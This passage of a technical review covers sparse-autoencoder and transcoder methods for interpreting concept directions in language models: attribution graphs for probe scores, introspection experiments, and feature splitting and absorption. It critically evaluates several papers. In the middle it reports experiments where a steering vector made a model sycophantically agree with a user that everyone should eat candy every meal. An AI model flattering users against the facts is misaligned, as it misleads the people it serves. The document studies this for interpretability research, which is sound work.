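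In the earlier case where slurs, threats and mockery have perpendicular directions, the toxicity direction is exactly the sum of those three directions, each multiplied by 0.58.

The answer may not be unique, because a dictionary has many more decoder vectors than dimensions. Take c = (0.6, 0.8) and a dictionary with the decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). Then c equals

- 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1)
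- 0.75 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.35 × (0, 1)

Both decompositions are exact and use two features, but they would describe the concept differently. A transcoder adds another difficulty because it learns its decoder vectors from MLP outputs. The embedding and the attention layers also contribute to a direction in the residual stream, and training does not encourage the decoder vectors to describe those contributions with only a few features.

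Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found that passing a concept direction through an SAE's encoder to see which features become active gives misleading results. They estimated a vector for corrigibility from 340 pairs of prompts at layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, then ran both that vector and a vector of zeros through the SAE. The table gives the activations of the four features that were among the five most active for both vectors.

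| Feature | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

When the SAE encodes a vector of zeros, any feature activations come only from its biases. The corrigibility vector is much shorter than an ordinary activation vector, so the biases dominate its encoding too. Scaling the vector up doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary activations are strongly negative in the direction of feature 4888 whatever the text, and the SAE has learned a bias of about +86 to cancel this. Subtracting one set of activations from another removes the negative component, but the SAE still adds the bias, so the feature fires on the difference vector.

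The encoder also can't represent negative coefficients, because a feature's activation is never below zero. Of the features active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the trait. The corrigibility vector should point away from these features, but the SAE gives them an activation of zero.

Worse, a negative component along one feature can appear as a positive component along another. Feature 14004 fired strongly on the prompts without the trait, so the corrigibility vector points away from it. The cosine between features 14004 and 3517 is −0.82, so pointing away from 14004 is almost the same as pointing towards 3517. The SAE therefore activated feature 3517, although that feature rarely fired on either set of prompts.

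Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two sets of prompts separately and then subtracting, but they left testing this to future work. If three features have activations of (3, 0, 1) on a toxic text and (0, 2, 1) on its clean version, the difference is (3, −2, 0). This keeps the negative coefficient, and the SAE encodes only ordinary activations. However, the result includes the errors of two reconstructions. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses a similar method as a baseline, building a steering vector from the largest and smallest differences in average activation.

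Gradient pursuit avoids the bias problem because it uses only the decoder vectors. The forum post *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* applied it to a sycophancy direction at layer 20 of the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3 Mini. The direction came from the difference between sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to multiple-choice questions. Adding this direction made the model agree with a user who claimed that everyone should eat candy for every meal.

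The three features in the decomposition had no obvious connection with flattery. One was active on answers (some of them wrong), another on repeated phrases, and the third after the answer to a multiple-choice question. The features may partly reflect the format of the questions. Steering with the three-feature version was also less effective. On the candy prompt, the model often began with "Yes, I agree" and then said candy for every meal was a bad idea. In Gemma and Gemma 2, the experimenters found no sparse combination that reproduced the effect of sycophancy steering.

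The feature that seemed to respond to repeated phrases also fired most strongly on the correct option in 56.1% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. It predicted correct answers much less well on TruthfulQA, another benchmark. The texts that activate the feature would not, on their own, have suggested a connection with correct answers.

### Cleaning a concept direction with an SAE

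Researchers can also use a dictionary to change the concept direction. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, start from the idea that a difference of means contains noise from irrelevant features of the texts. They encode each text's activations with an SAE and give every feature the score

|average on positive texts − average on negative texts| / (variance on positive texts + variance on negative texts)

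One method multiplies the activations of the k highest-scoring SAE features by a factor m, decodes the result and adds back the SAE's original reconstruction error. It then estimates the concept direction from the resulting model activations.

The score does not measure how much a feature contributes to the direction. A feature whose averages differ by 2, with a variance of 1 on each side, scores 1. Another whose averages differ by 0.2, with a variance of 0.05 on each side, scores 2 and ranks higher. The score also depends on the scale of the activations, because its denominator is a variance and not a standard deviation. Doubling a feature's activations and halving its decoder vector leaves its output unchanged but halves its score.

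Since the SAE's error goes back in, the only change to each activation vector is the extra weight on the selected features. The cleaned difference of means is therefore

v′ = v + (m − 1) × (sum of Δaⱼ dⱼ over the selected features)

where Δaⱼ is the difference in feature j's average activation between the two sets. The method doesn't remove the noise. It makes the noise small compared with the selected features, and the tested values of m went up to 100.

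Zhao and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards six concepts, including sycophancy, corrigibility and political speech. Cleaning raised the success rate by 2 to 16 percentage points for the difference of means and by 4 to 14 points for a linear probe. For political speech, the success rate with the difference of means rose from 20% to 36%. They used 50 prompts for each concept, so a gain of 2 points is one extra success. Cleaning also allows up to 35 combinations of k and m, so it can be tuned more than the plain vectors can.

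When Zhao and colleagues amplified the features outside the top k, steering usually got worse, as expected if those features were noise, but in some cases it barely changed. They suggest that relevant information is spread over many features, including some that their score leaves out.

A cleaned vector may steer better, but it is unsuitable for testing whether a feature in the same SAE matches the concept. Suppose v is (1, 1), the selected feature has decoder vector (1, 0), and its average activation differs by 0.5 between the two sets. With m = 10, the cleaned vector is (5.5, 1), and its cosine with the feature rises from 0.71 to 0.98. Most of the improvement comes from adding the feature to the vector. A fair test would compare the features with the original direction, or with one estimated from other texts without the SAE.

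### Matching features between layers

Cosine similarity can also link features in different layers, which is useful when a concept direction comes from layer 22 but may have started to form much earlier in the model. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, trace a feature backwards through Gemma 2 2B. They scale all decoder vectors to length 1, then match the feature with decoder vector f to the feature in another dictionary whose decoder vector dₖ gives the largest f · dₖ.

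Laptev and colleagues search for a feature's best match separately in SAEs on the previous layer's residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. If the match in the previous stream is close and the other two are poor, the feature probably already existed and passed through unchanged. A poor match in the previous stream and a close one in the MLP output suggest that the MLP created the feature. They trace features further back one layer at a time, because a feature's meaning can change a great deal over many layers.

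A feature vector and a concept direction can be compared only if they belong to the same space. The attention SAEs published for this model work on vectors with 2,048 entries, taken before the attention sublayer's last step, while residual stream vectors have 2,304. Laptev and colleagues therefore had to train their own attention SAEs.

They then tested the matches on four text datasets, where the size of the cosines generally reflected which matched features were active together with the target. They also switched off matched features to see whether the target would disappear. Switching off the closest match worked much better than switching off one picked at random from the five closest, although the choice mattered less when the match was in the attention or MLP output alone.

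A feature's close matches are mostly in nearby layers. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) took one feature in layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B and found its closest match in each of the other layers. The matches in neighbouring layers had high cosine similarity to the original feature, but both the similarity and the matches' steering effects tended to fall with distance. Adding the original feature's decoder vector to the residual stream in earlier layers steered the model about as well as adding it in layer 28. The direction therefore still worked in those layers, even where the SAE had no closely matching feature.

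*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that two features can write in similar directions without ever being active on the same tokens, and that a high cosine does not show that one causes the other. Features that each have a low cosine with a later feature can also activate it together. For example, sixteen features with perpendicular decoder vectors of length 1 each have a cosine of only 0.25 with the sum of those vectors. If all sixteen are equally active, their combined output points exactly along that sum and can activate a later feature that reads that direction. A search that required a cosine of at least 0.3 would miss all sixteen.

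## Tracing which features produce a concept score

A projection contribution includes only what a feature itself writes along the concept direction. A feature that writes nothing along that direction can still raise the score by activating a later feature that writes along it.

Suppose the concept direction is (0, 1) and an early feature for insults about intelligence has activation 2 and decoder vector (1, 0). Its projection contribution is 2 × 0 = 0. A later feature has encoder vector (1, 0), bias −0.5 and decoder vector (0, 3), so its activation is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and it contributes 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 to the score. A ranking by projection contribution would put the insult feature at the bottom. But if a researcher switches the insult feature off, the later feature no longer activates and the score falls by 4.5.

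Effects like this don't add up the way projection contributions do. Switching off either feature costs 4.5, although the two together supply only 4.5.

Attention creates more indirect routes from a feature to the score. A feature that fires on a slur mid-sentence may write information that attention heads carry to the last token, where the researcher measures the score. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens some of these routes but doesn't remove them.

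### A probe score as the target of a graph

An attribution graph follows these routes. Its usual target is the score of a possible next token, which the model computes as a dot product between the final stream vector and a fixed vector for that token. Any other direction can take the place of the token's vector. Palit and colleagues end the graph at a concept score instead, and call the method Concept-Targeted Attribution. For a concept direction c and a score taken just before the MLP in layer m, the edge from feature s to the score is

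A(s→score) = aₛ × the sum over ℓ from ℓₛ to m − 1 of c · J(ℓ) dₛ(ℓ)

This is the formula for an edge between two features, with c replacing the target feature's encoder vector. The circuit-tracer library can also build such graphs, and its PyPI page lists a demonstration with directions as targets.

Researchers calculate a feature's indirect influence by multiplying the effects along each path. In the example above, the insult feature adds 2 to the later feature's input, and each unit of the later feature's activation adds 3 to the score, so the path contributes 6. The later feature's bias contributes −1.5, for a total of 4.5. Removing the insult feature lowers the score by 4.5 rather than 6, because the later feature's activation can't go below zero. A graph can therefore show the right features but the wrong effect sizes, so researchers also need to test it by ablation.

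Palit and colleagues want to trace a concept rather than the next word because a model can represent a concept without expressing it in that word. In their example, a neutral report quotes a toxic message and then mentions the platform, and the model may well continue with "removed". A graph for that word explains the continuation but not how the model recognised the quotation as toxic.

### Four concepts in two models

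The method was applied to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B with openly available cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). For each concept, the difference of means was computed at the last token of 5,000 texts with the concept and 5,000 without it, none longer than 60 tokens. The layer used was the one where the concept score rose most steeply.

| Concept | Texts compared | Gemma: layer, accuracy | Llama: layer, accuracy |
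|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Toxic sentences and cleaned-up versions | 22, 90.0% | 14, 90.9% |
| Sentiment | Positive and negative film reviews | 21, 80.1% | 15, 63.0% |
| Reasoning | Questions that need several facts and questions that need one | 15, 87.6% | 9, 76.5% |
| Truthfulness | True and false statements | 14, 88.2% | 1, 55.2% |

Palit and colleagues also applied Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which removes from each direction whatever it shares with the directions before it in the list. Afterwards, no two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.069 in absolute value. The procedure makes vectors perpendicular whatever their original angles, so this result can't confirm their conclusion that the four concepts are at right angles in the model itself. The relevant evidence would be the cosines before orthogonalisation.

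### Removing the features

For each of 50 prompts per concept, Palit and colleagues built two graphs, one ending at the concept score and one at the model's next token. In each graph they kept the features that together accounted for 80% of the influence on the target. They then sorted these features into three groups: those only in the concept score's graph, those only in the token's graph, and those in both. They removed one group at a time and recorded the new concept score and how often the model's top token changed. The table gives both results for Gemma.

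| Concept | Original score | Without probe-only features | Without token-only features | Without shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.52 | 41.28 (0%) | 101.82 (100%) | 36.50 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.31 | −12.11 (0%) | 28.70 (100%) | 0.57 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.44 | −16.39 (0%) | −20.91 (92%) | −11.24 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.87 | 29.84 (25%) | 41.84 (100%) | 2.93 (67%) |

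The result is clearest for toxicity. Removing about 190 probe-only features lowers the score from 102.52 to 41.28 and never changes the token, whereas removing about 347 token-only features changes the token every time and lowers the score by only 0.70.

Truthfulness fits the pattern less well. Removing the probe-only features lowers the score by 12.03, less than a third of its original value, and changes the token on 25% of prompts.

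Scores in Llama are much smaller, but the toxicity score behaves similarly, falling from 0.43 to −0.10 with no change of token. For truthfulness, removing the probe-only features leaves the score at 0.11. There are only about 11 of these features because the chosen layer is the second in the model, and the probe, with 55.2% accuracy, barely detects the concept. For sentiment, the score goes from −0.47 to 2.40, which is five times as far from zero, although Palit and colleagues describe the change as a reduction in the score's magnitude.

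Much of what produces the concept scores for toxicity and truthfulness also helps to choose the next token. For toxicity in Gemma, removing about 166 shared features lowers the score by 66.02, more than removing the probe-only features does. For truthfulness, removing the shared features takes away 93% of the score. These results make it hard to fully accept the paper's conclusion that a model's internal representation of a concept and its choice of the next token depend on separate circuits.

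### How much the selection guarantees

The probe-only features are in the graph because the method found that they influence the score, so removing them should change it. The same applies to a meaningless direction, such as the difference of means between two randomly chosen groups of texts. Every prompt has some score along that direction, and removing the features that produce it would probably shift the score a great deal. The fall from 102.52 to 41.28 is therefore no evidence that the direction represents toxicity.

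The ablation's effect is some evidence that the graph is accurate, because the effect could have been far smaller than the graph implied. The graph treats attention patterns as fixed and active features as linear, but a real ablation can push features across their thresholds, and other features might have made up for the loss.

The selection also partly explains the unchanged tokens. Any feature with a large influence on the token's score is in the token's graph, and the probe-only group excludes features in the graph, so those left in the group have little influence on the token almost by definition.

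Layer order also limits which features can affect a score. The model computes the toxicity score at layer 22, so token-only features in layers 23 to 25 can't affect it. For truthfulness in Llama, nearly the whole model comes after the probe. About 359 token-only features change that score by just 0.02, but most of them probably act too late to change it.

The token-only ablation is a partial control. It removes more features than the probe-only ablation and barely changes the toxicity score, so the fall in the score under the probe-only ablation isn't simply damage from deleting a couple of hundred features. But the token-only features have little influence on the score anyway. A stricter control would remove an equal number of randomly chosen active features with similar activations from the same layers. Another would repeat the procedure for a direction estimated from shuffled labels. The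 experiment includes neither control, only the unmodified model and the three ablations.

Because the ranking ignores signs, a group can contain both features that raise the score and features that lower it, so removing the group may move the score in either direction. In Llama, removing the shared features raises the toxicity score from 0.43 to 0.67.

### Predicting accuracy from the shape of the graph

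Palit and colleagues also tested whether the graphs differ between layers where a probe works well and those where it works badly. They built about 10,400 graphs, using 100 prompts for each concept at every layer of Gemma. They described each graph by 35 numbers, such as its density and how much of the influence is concentrated in a few nodes, and averaged these over the prompts. They then used a gradient-boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, to predict the probe's accuracy from the averages.

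On held-out combinations of concept and layer, the predictions ranked the true accuracies in nearly the right order (Spearman correlation 0.91) and explained 84% of their variance. A baseline that predicted each layer's average accuracy across concepts had a correlation of only 0.08. When Palit and colleagues shuffled the accuracies 200 times, no shuffle came close to the real result. Graphs from the more accurate layers tended to be denser, with stronger activations and influence concentrated in fewer nodes, though for truthfulness only density clearly differed.

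Similarity between neighbouring layers may account for some of the 0.91. The test held out each combination of concept and layer, but for the same concept, layer 15 could be in the test set while layers 14 and 16 were in the training set. From the middle of the network onwards, graphs for adjacent layers have an overlap of about 0.9 (features in both graphs divided by features in either). If accuracy also changes slowly with depth, the model can do well by interpolating between layers.

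Holding out a whole concept avoids this problem. In Gemma, the correlation was still 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning, which suggests that the graphs contain information about probe quality. In Llama, it ranged from −0.74 to 0.48. The ordinary test on Llama gave a correlation of 0.81, but when Palit and colleagues subtracted each concept's average accuracy, it fell to 0.34, with a confidence interval that included zero.

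They suggest that graph shape could show, without a probe, how well a layer represents a concept. But the method currently needs a probe direction as the target of each graph and known probe accuracies to train the predictor.

### How many features predict the score

To see how much individual features matter, Palit and colleagues took 100 prompts per concept and recorded which of 100 features were present in each prompt's graph. From this record, they used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights, to predict how far each prompt's score lay from the boundary between the two classes.

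A few features predicted toxicity scores well. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was above 0.66 at every layer and peaked at 0.86 at layer 10. Two first-layer features, each present in roughly half the prompts, accounted for most of this correlation. Feature 8116 fires on derogatory language about mental capacity, and feature 4345 fires on expletives and targeted slurs. Each shifted the predicted score by more than 17 points when it fired.

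The other concepts had no comparable features:

- For sentiment, the regression explained at most 23% of the variance, at layer 10, and only 8% at layer 21, where the probe was most accurate. Judging a film review can depend on negation or metaphor, which a list of active features may not capture.
- For reasoning, it explained at most 14%. One feature appeared in 71 reasoning prompts and in none of the simple recall prompts, but it fires on choices such as "formal or casual". It seems to detect the form of a comparison question rather than reasoning.
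- For truthfulness, the correlation peaked at 0.66 at layer 12. Several of the useful features were present in only 14 to 21 of the 100 prompts, and the ones that indicated falsehood had larger weights than the ones that indicated truth.

The slur feature also had the largest weight in the sentiment regression. It is the feature mentioned earlier that appeared in 87 of 100 film-review prompts and seemed to detect the type of text. Film reviews rarely contain many slurs, so "expletives and targeted slurs" can't fully describe what activates it.

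Palit and colleagues also describe feature 14198 in layer 9 in two ways. In one place they call it a truth detector that fires on factual claims in news reports, and in another they say it specialises in city names. Both descriptions could be accurate if the feature responds to the city names that open many news reports, but then it would have little to do with truth.

The regression shows only which features are associated with a high score. A slur activates the slur feature, but it would raise the toxicity score even if the model detected it in some other way. The regression also didn't account for how strongly each feature fired. In the toxicity ablations, Palit and colleagues removed more than 160 features at a time, so the results don't show how much either first-layer feature contributes to the score.

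They found that the most predictive features appeared in the graphs 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, and they interpret these features as a stable core that the model uses across prompts. But most features in a large dictionary are active on very few texts, so any feature for common insults would also appear much more often than a random feature on a set of toxic sentences.

### A few gates and hundreds of thousands of carriers

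A larger experiment shows how different direct and indirect contributions can be. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied whether a language model can detect changes to its activations. To compute a vector for a concept such as bread, they subtracted the average activation for 100 unrelated words from the activation for "Tell me about bread". They added four times this vector to the residual stream at layer 37 of the 62-layer Gemma 3 27B, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Another language model judged the answers. Across 500 concepts, the model reported an injected thought in about 38% of trials with an injection and in none without.

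The question has a yes-or-no answer, so the natural target is the difference between the scores of "Yes" and "No". Macar and colleagues used per-layer transcoders with about 262,000 features each. They multiplied each feature's activation by the dot product of its decoder vector and the direction from "No" to "Yes". The result is a projection contribution along an answer direction instead of a concept direction.

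The 200 features that pushed hardest towards "No" were called gates. Gates tend to be most active when nothing is injected, and they weaken when someone injects a concept vector or its opposite. The top-ranked gate, in layer 45, fires in ordinary text just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no".

Macar and colleagues tested the gates by injecting a concept while resetting gates to their activations from a run without an injection. As they reset more of the 200 gates, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead gave the gates their values from an injected run without injecting the concept, detection rose to at most 25.1%, so the gates account for only part of the effect. When the model's answer had to begin with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", resetting the gates lowered the rate at which it named the concept only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

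The 200 features that pushed most strongly towards "Yes" had no measurable effect in the same tests. This is relevant to the worry about selection, because Macar and colleagues chose both sets by the same formula and only one had a measurable effect. Part of the difference may arise because resetting a feature changes nothing if the feature is equally active with and without the injection. A feature can make a large direct contribution to an answer without being responsible for a change in that answer.

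The candidates for what turns the gates down are earlier features whose activation rises with the strength of the injection and whose decoder vectors have a negative dot product with a gate's encoder vector. These features are called evidence carriers. A carrier can act by weakening a feature that promotes "No", without writing anything in the direction of "Yes", so a ranking by direct contribution could easily miss it. Some carriers are specific to a concept, such as one for geological terms that responds to an injection of "granite". Others respond to interjections and informal phrases.

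There are many carriers, and each has very little effect. Resetting 441,000 of them, about 7% of the features in the 24 layers after the injection, lowered detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. Giving them the values they had with the injection in a run without one raised detection to only about 10.5%. In six example concepts, removing the carriers' response roughly doubled the top gate's activation, while removing features with weak links to the gate left it nearly unchanged. That comparison also relies on the transcoder's weights to choose the features, but it shows that the weights distinguish features that affect the gate from those that don't.

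The number of features responsible for an answer depends on how far from the output one counts them. Close to the output, 200 or fewer features account for most of the change in detection, but further back it takes hundreds of thousands.

Macar and colleagues checked the circuit using steering attribution. For each feature, this method multiplies how fast the feature's activation changes with the injection strength by how fast the answer changes with the feature's activation. It then adds up this product as the strength rises from zero to its full value, which accounts for thresholds that a calculation at a single strength would miss. In the example that opened this section, the later feature stays off until the insult feature reaches 0.5, and the score then rises by 3 per unit until the insult feature reaches 2. The total is 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, which matches the ablation, while the path calculation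 at full strength gave 6.

In the resulting graph for "bread", the top gate was again a major node. Macar and colleagues call this independent confirmation, but the graph and the ablations use the same transcoders, so a fault in the transcoders' dictionary could affect both.

### Objections to the dictionary and the thresholds

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) objects to this account because it depends on a separately trained dictionary, a language model as judge, and components picked by a threshold on attribution scores. The model's own computation may not divide into the features the transcoders found.

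Zou and colleagues designed a task that avoids the first two problems. The model receives ten labelled tokens, and the experimenters add a concept vector at one of them or at none. The model must then output the label of the altered token or "none". Its first output token determines the answer, so the task needs no judge. They studied attention heads rather than transcoder features, in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

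They found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers of each model that affect whether it reports a position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer that help select the position. When they set the gate heads' outputs to those from an injection at one token and the router heads' outputs to those from an injection at another, the models named the router heads' token in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' token in only 3% to 5%.

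Their selection also uses an arbitrary cut-off, since they fixed the number of heads at 32 after trying other values. They trained a selector to find the heads with the largest effect on reporting, so a large effect is again partly guaranteed. But they tested the heads on concepts and tokens that they hadn't used for training, and the selected heads had larger effects on validation data than random sets of 32 from the same layers. Palit and colleagues' ablations lack such a size-matched comparison.

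Both accounts may be right. Macar and colleagues found that ablating any one attention layer had little effect on detection, but a group of heads spread over several layers could still contribute to it. Zou and colleagues used a different task and smaller models, and they leave the role of the MLPs to future work. Macar and colleagues made their changes in the outputs of the model's own MLPs, so those directions do affect its answers, even if the model doesn't process each direction as a unit.

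The same objections apply to Concept-Targeted Attribution. If the CLT has no feature for some part of how the model detects toxicity, that part ends up in the error terms, and ablating features will not remove it. A feature's group also depends on the cut-off at 80% of the influence. A feature that just misses the cut-off for the token's graph counts as probe-only, although its influence on the token may be almost as large as that of a shared feature. Repeating the ablations with other cut-offs, such as 70% and 90%, would show how much the apparent separation between concept and token depends on that choice.

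## Feature splitting and absorption

Of the two features that best predicted toxicity scores in Gemma-2-2B, one covered insults about mental capacity and the other covered slurs. A smaller dictionary might have had a single feature for both. Researchers call this feature splitting, where one feature in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Together, the narrower features still cover the original concept, so the main risk is finding one and overlooking the rest.

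Feature absorption is harder to notice. The dictionary has a feature for a general concept and another for a special case, but only the narrower feature fires in the special case, and its decoder vector includes the general concept's direction. For example, a toxicity feature might fire on almost every insult except "idiot", because a separate feature for that word also writes the toxicity direction. Reading the texts that activate the toxicity feature would not reveal the gap, because "idiot" would be missing from them.

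### From base64 to first letters

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting for base64, a way of writing any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Their 512-feature dictionary had one base64 feature, their 4,096-feature dictionary had three, and their 16,384-feature dictionary had many more. Of the three, one fired mainly on letters and another on digits. The third had no obvious pattern, but when they decoded its strongest examples, they found ordinary text, which the other two features' top examples did not contain.

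They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would contain an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser summary of roughly the same set. If so, choosing the right number of features matters less than it seems. Their dictionaries did not form a strict tree, though, since features from one size sometimes merged as well as split in the next.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting using the first letter of a word, a concept with a definite answer. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few solved examples followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:", and recorded the activations at the word "dog". For each letter, they trained a linear probe and looked for the SAE feature whose encoder vector was closest to the probe. Usually, one or two features were clearly closer than the rest.

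They scored features by F1, which combines precision P (the share of a feature's firings that are correct) with recall R (the share of the right cases on which it fires):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A feature that fires on 70 of 100 words beginning with S, and on nothing else, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.7 and an F1 of 0.82. In tests of hundreds of SAEs, the features never did as well as the probes. SAEs with few active features per token tended to have precise letter features with low recall, while those with many active features tended to have less precise ones with higher recall.

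Chanin and colleagues detected splitting with a k-sparse probe, a classifier limited to k features. If going from k to k + 1 features raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted the extra feature as part of a split. For the letter L in one SAE, the second feature raised F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01. One of the first two features fired on tokens beginning with lowercase L, and the other on tokens beginning with uppercase L.

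They found absorption by looking at the words that a letter feature missed. In an SAE for layer 3, feature 6510 detected words beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired there instead. Its cosine similarity with the S probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating feature 1085 made the model much less likely to answer "S". The ablation had no significant effect if they removed the S direction from the feature's decoder vector beforehand.

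The absorption rate measures how often this happens. Chanin and colleagues take the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the letter's split features fires. For each other feature active on these tokens, they estimate how much ablating it changes the correct letter's score minus the average score of the wrong letters. A token counts as a case of absorption if the largest effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and the feature responsible has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens the probe classifies correctly.

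Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, including ones they trained on small Llama and Qwen models. In the Gemma SAEs, the rate rose with the number of features and with sparsity. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because the metric leaves out cases where several features absorb the concept together or where the main feature fires weakly. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then copied the letter to the final token and ablations at the word itself have little effect.

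These tests have since become standard. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses them to evaluate a new SAE design and adds the condition that a feature represents a letter only if its F1 exceeds 0.4. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the absorption test takes about 12 minutes for a 16,000-feature SAE on Gemma-2-2B, after a one-time setup.

### Why sparsity favours absorption

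Suppose a general concept has direction (1, 0), and a narrower concept, which occurs only when the general one is present, has direction (0, 1). A text with only the general concept has activation vector (1, 0), and a text with both has (1, 1).

A dictionary could have one feature for each direction, both of which fire on the second text. Or it could replace the narrow feature with a merged one whose decoder vector is (1, 1) / √2. With an activation of √2, the merged feature reproduces (1, 1) by itself, so the general feature has to stay off on the second text. It does if its encoder vector is (1, −1), because the dot product is 1 on the first text and 0 on the second.

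| | Separate features | Merged feature |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active features when both concepts are present | 2 | 1 |
| Total activation when both are present | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average total activation, if 20% of texts have only the general concept and 5% have both | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Merging loses no accuracy and lowers the sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this in which the merged decoder vector can be longer than 1, so the total activation falls from 2 to 1. They also trained small SAEs on artificial data with the frequencies in the table, and absorption appeared as predicted. When the same concepts occurred independently, each had its own feature. A TopK SAE also absorbed the general concept, since merging frees one of its k places for another feature.

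Absorption can also be partial. When the narrow concept occurred without the general one in 5% of its appearances, the general feature still fired on inputs with both concepts, but with an activation of 0.67 instead of 1.

All this can mislead someone matching features to a concept direction:

- The merged feature has a cosine of 0.71 with the general direction, so a search with a cut-off of 0.8 misses it.
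- The general feature's decoder vector is still (1, 0). It matches the direction perfectly even though the feature misses every narrow case. Only its encoder, with a cosine of 0.71, shows that something is wrong.
- Ablating the general feature changes nothing on the narrow cases, because it was already off. The concept stays intact there, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the feature has little to do with it.

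Real absorbing features match much less well than this. Chanin and colleagues found typical cosines of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, because a feature for a word also has to write everything else about that word. If this other content is perpendicular to the letter direction, a cosine of 0.12 means that it is about eight times as long as the letter component. In Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, the best of 16,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.09, so ranking by cosine can't separate most absorbing features from chance matches. Even the 0.025 cut-off in the absorption rate would let through about one random direction in nine, so that test relies mainly on the ablation.

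### Is there a right set of features?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that larger dictionaries do not eventually settle on a fixed list of features, contrary to what the conjecture about "true features" implies. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature breaks down into others). They argue that small dictionaries are incomplete and that the features of large ones are often not atomic, so no single size gives a list that is both complete and atomic.

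SAE stitching tests the first premise by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a feature lowers the reconstruction error, the smaller SAE lacked that information, and the feature is called novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented the information, and the added feature duplicates it. The feature can then replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of being added alongside them.

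Leask and colleagues tried this with eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. There were too many combinations to test, so they classified each feature by its highest decoder cosine similarity with any feature in the smaller SAE. In GPT-2, they counted features below 0.7 as novel, including 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE. One of these fires on "make sure", and its closest match in the smallest SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The smallest SAE's error was 0.59 higher on inputs that activated this feature than on other inputs. For the SAE that had the feature, the difference was 0.29.

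For the second premise, they trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder vectors of another SAE. It represented 49,152 decoder vectors using 2,304 meta-features, with about four active for each vector. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. To test such breakdowns, they gave a language model descriptions of one feature's meta-features and asked it to pick that feature out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% by chance.

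Sparsity can produce these combined features even when the parts are unrelated. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary has six features and uses two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one can have a feature for each of the nine combinations and use only one. Absorption reduces the number of active features in the same way, but it leaves a general feature that fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover, whereas here the larger dictionary no longer has any feature for "blue".

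The evidence for incompleteness is stronger than the evidence that features break down into smaller parts, because adding novel features directly reduces the error. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the parts it found leave much of each feature unexplained. Vectors that share a component can also be compressed even if the model does not use that component separately. For example, the Einstein feature could share a "German" direction with features for other Germans and still act as one unit.

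Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for canonical units by other methods or continuing to use SAEs with a dictionary size that suits the task. They acknowledge that their experiments don't show which size that is, and that they tested only two models and no very large SAEs. Someone who finds no toxicity feature in one dictionary should therefore try both a smaller and a larger one before concluding that the model has no such unit.

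### What a group of split features might be

Suppose a search finds five features that fire on different toxic texts. They might represent distinct subconcepts, such as threats, slurs and mockery. They might instead describe a shared subspace, in which the model represents each toxic text as a mixture of all five. Or each might cover part of a manifold, a curved line or surface within the larger space. For example, if the model represented severity as a position along a curve, each feature could cover a different range of severity.

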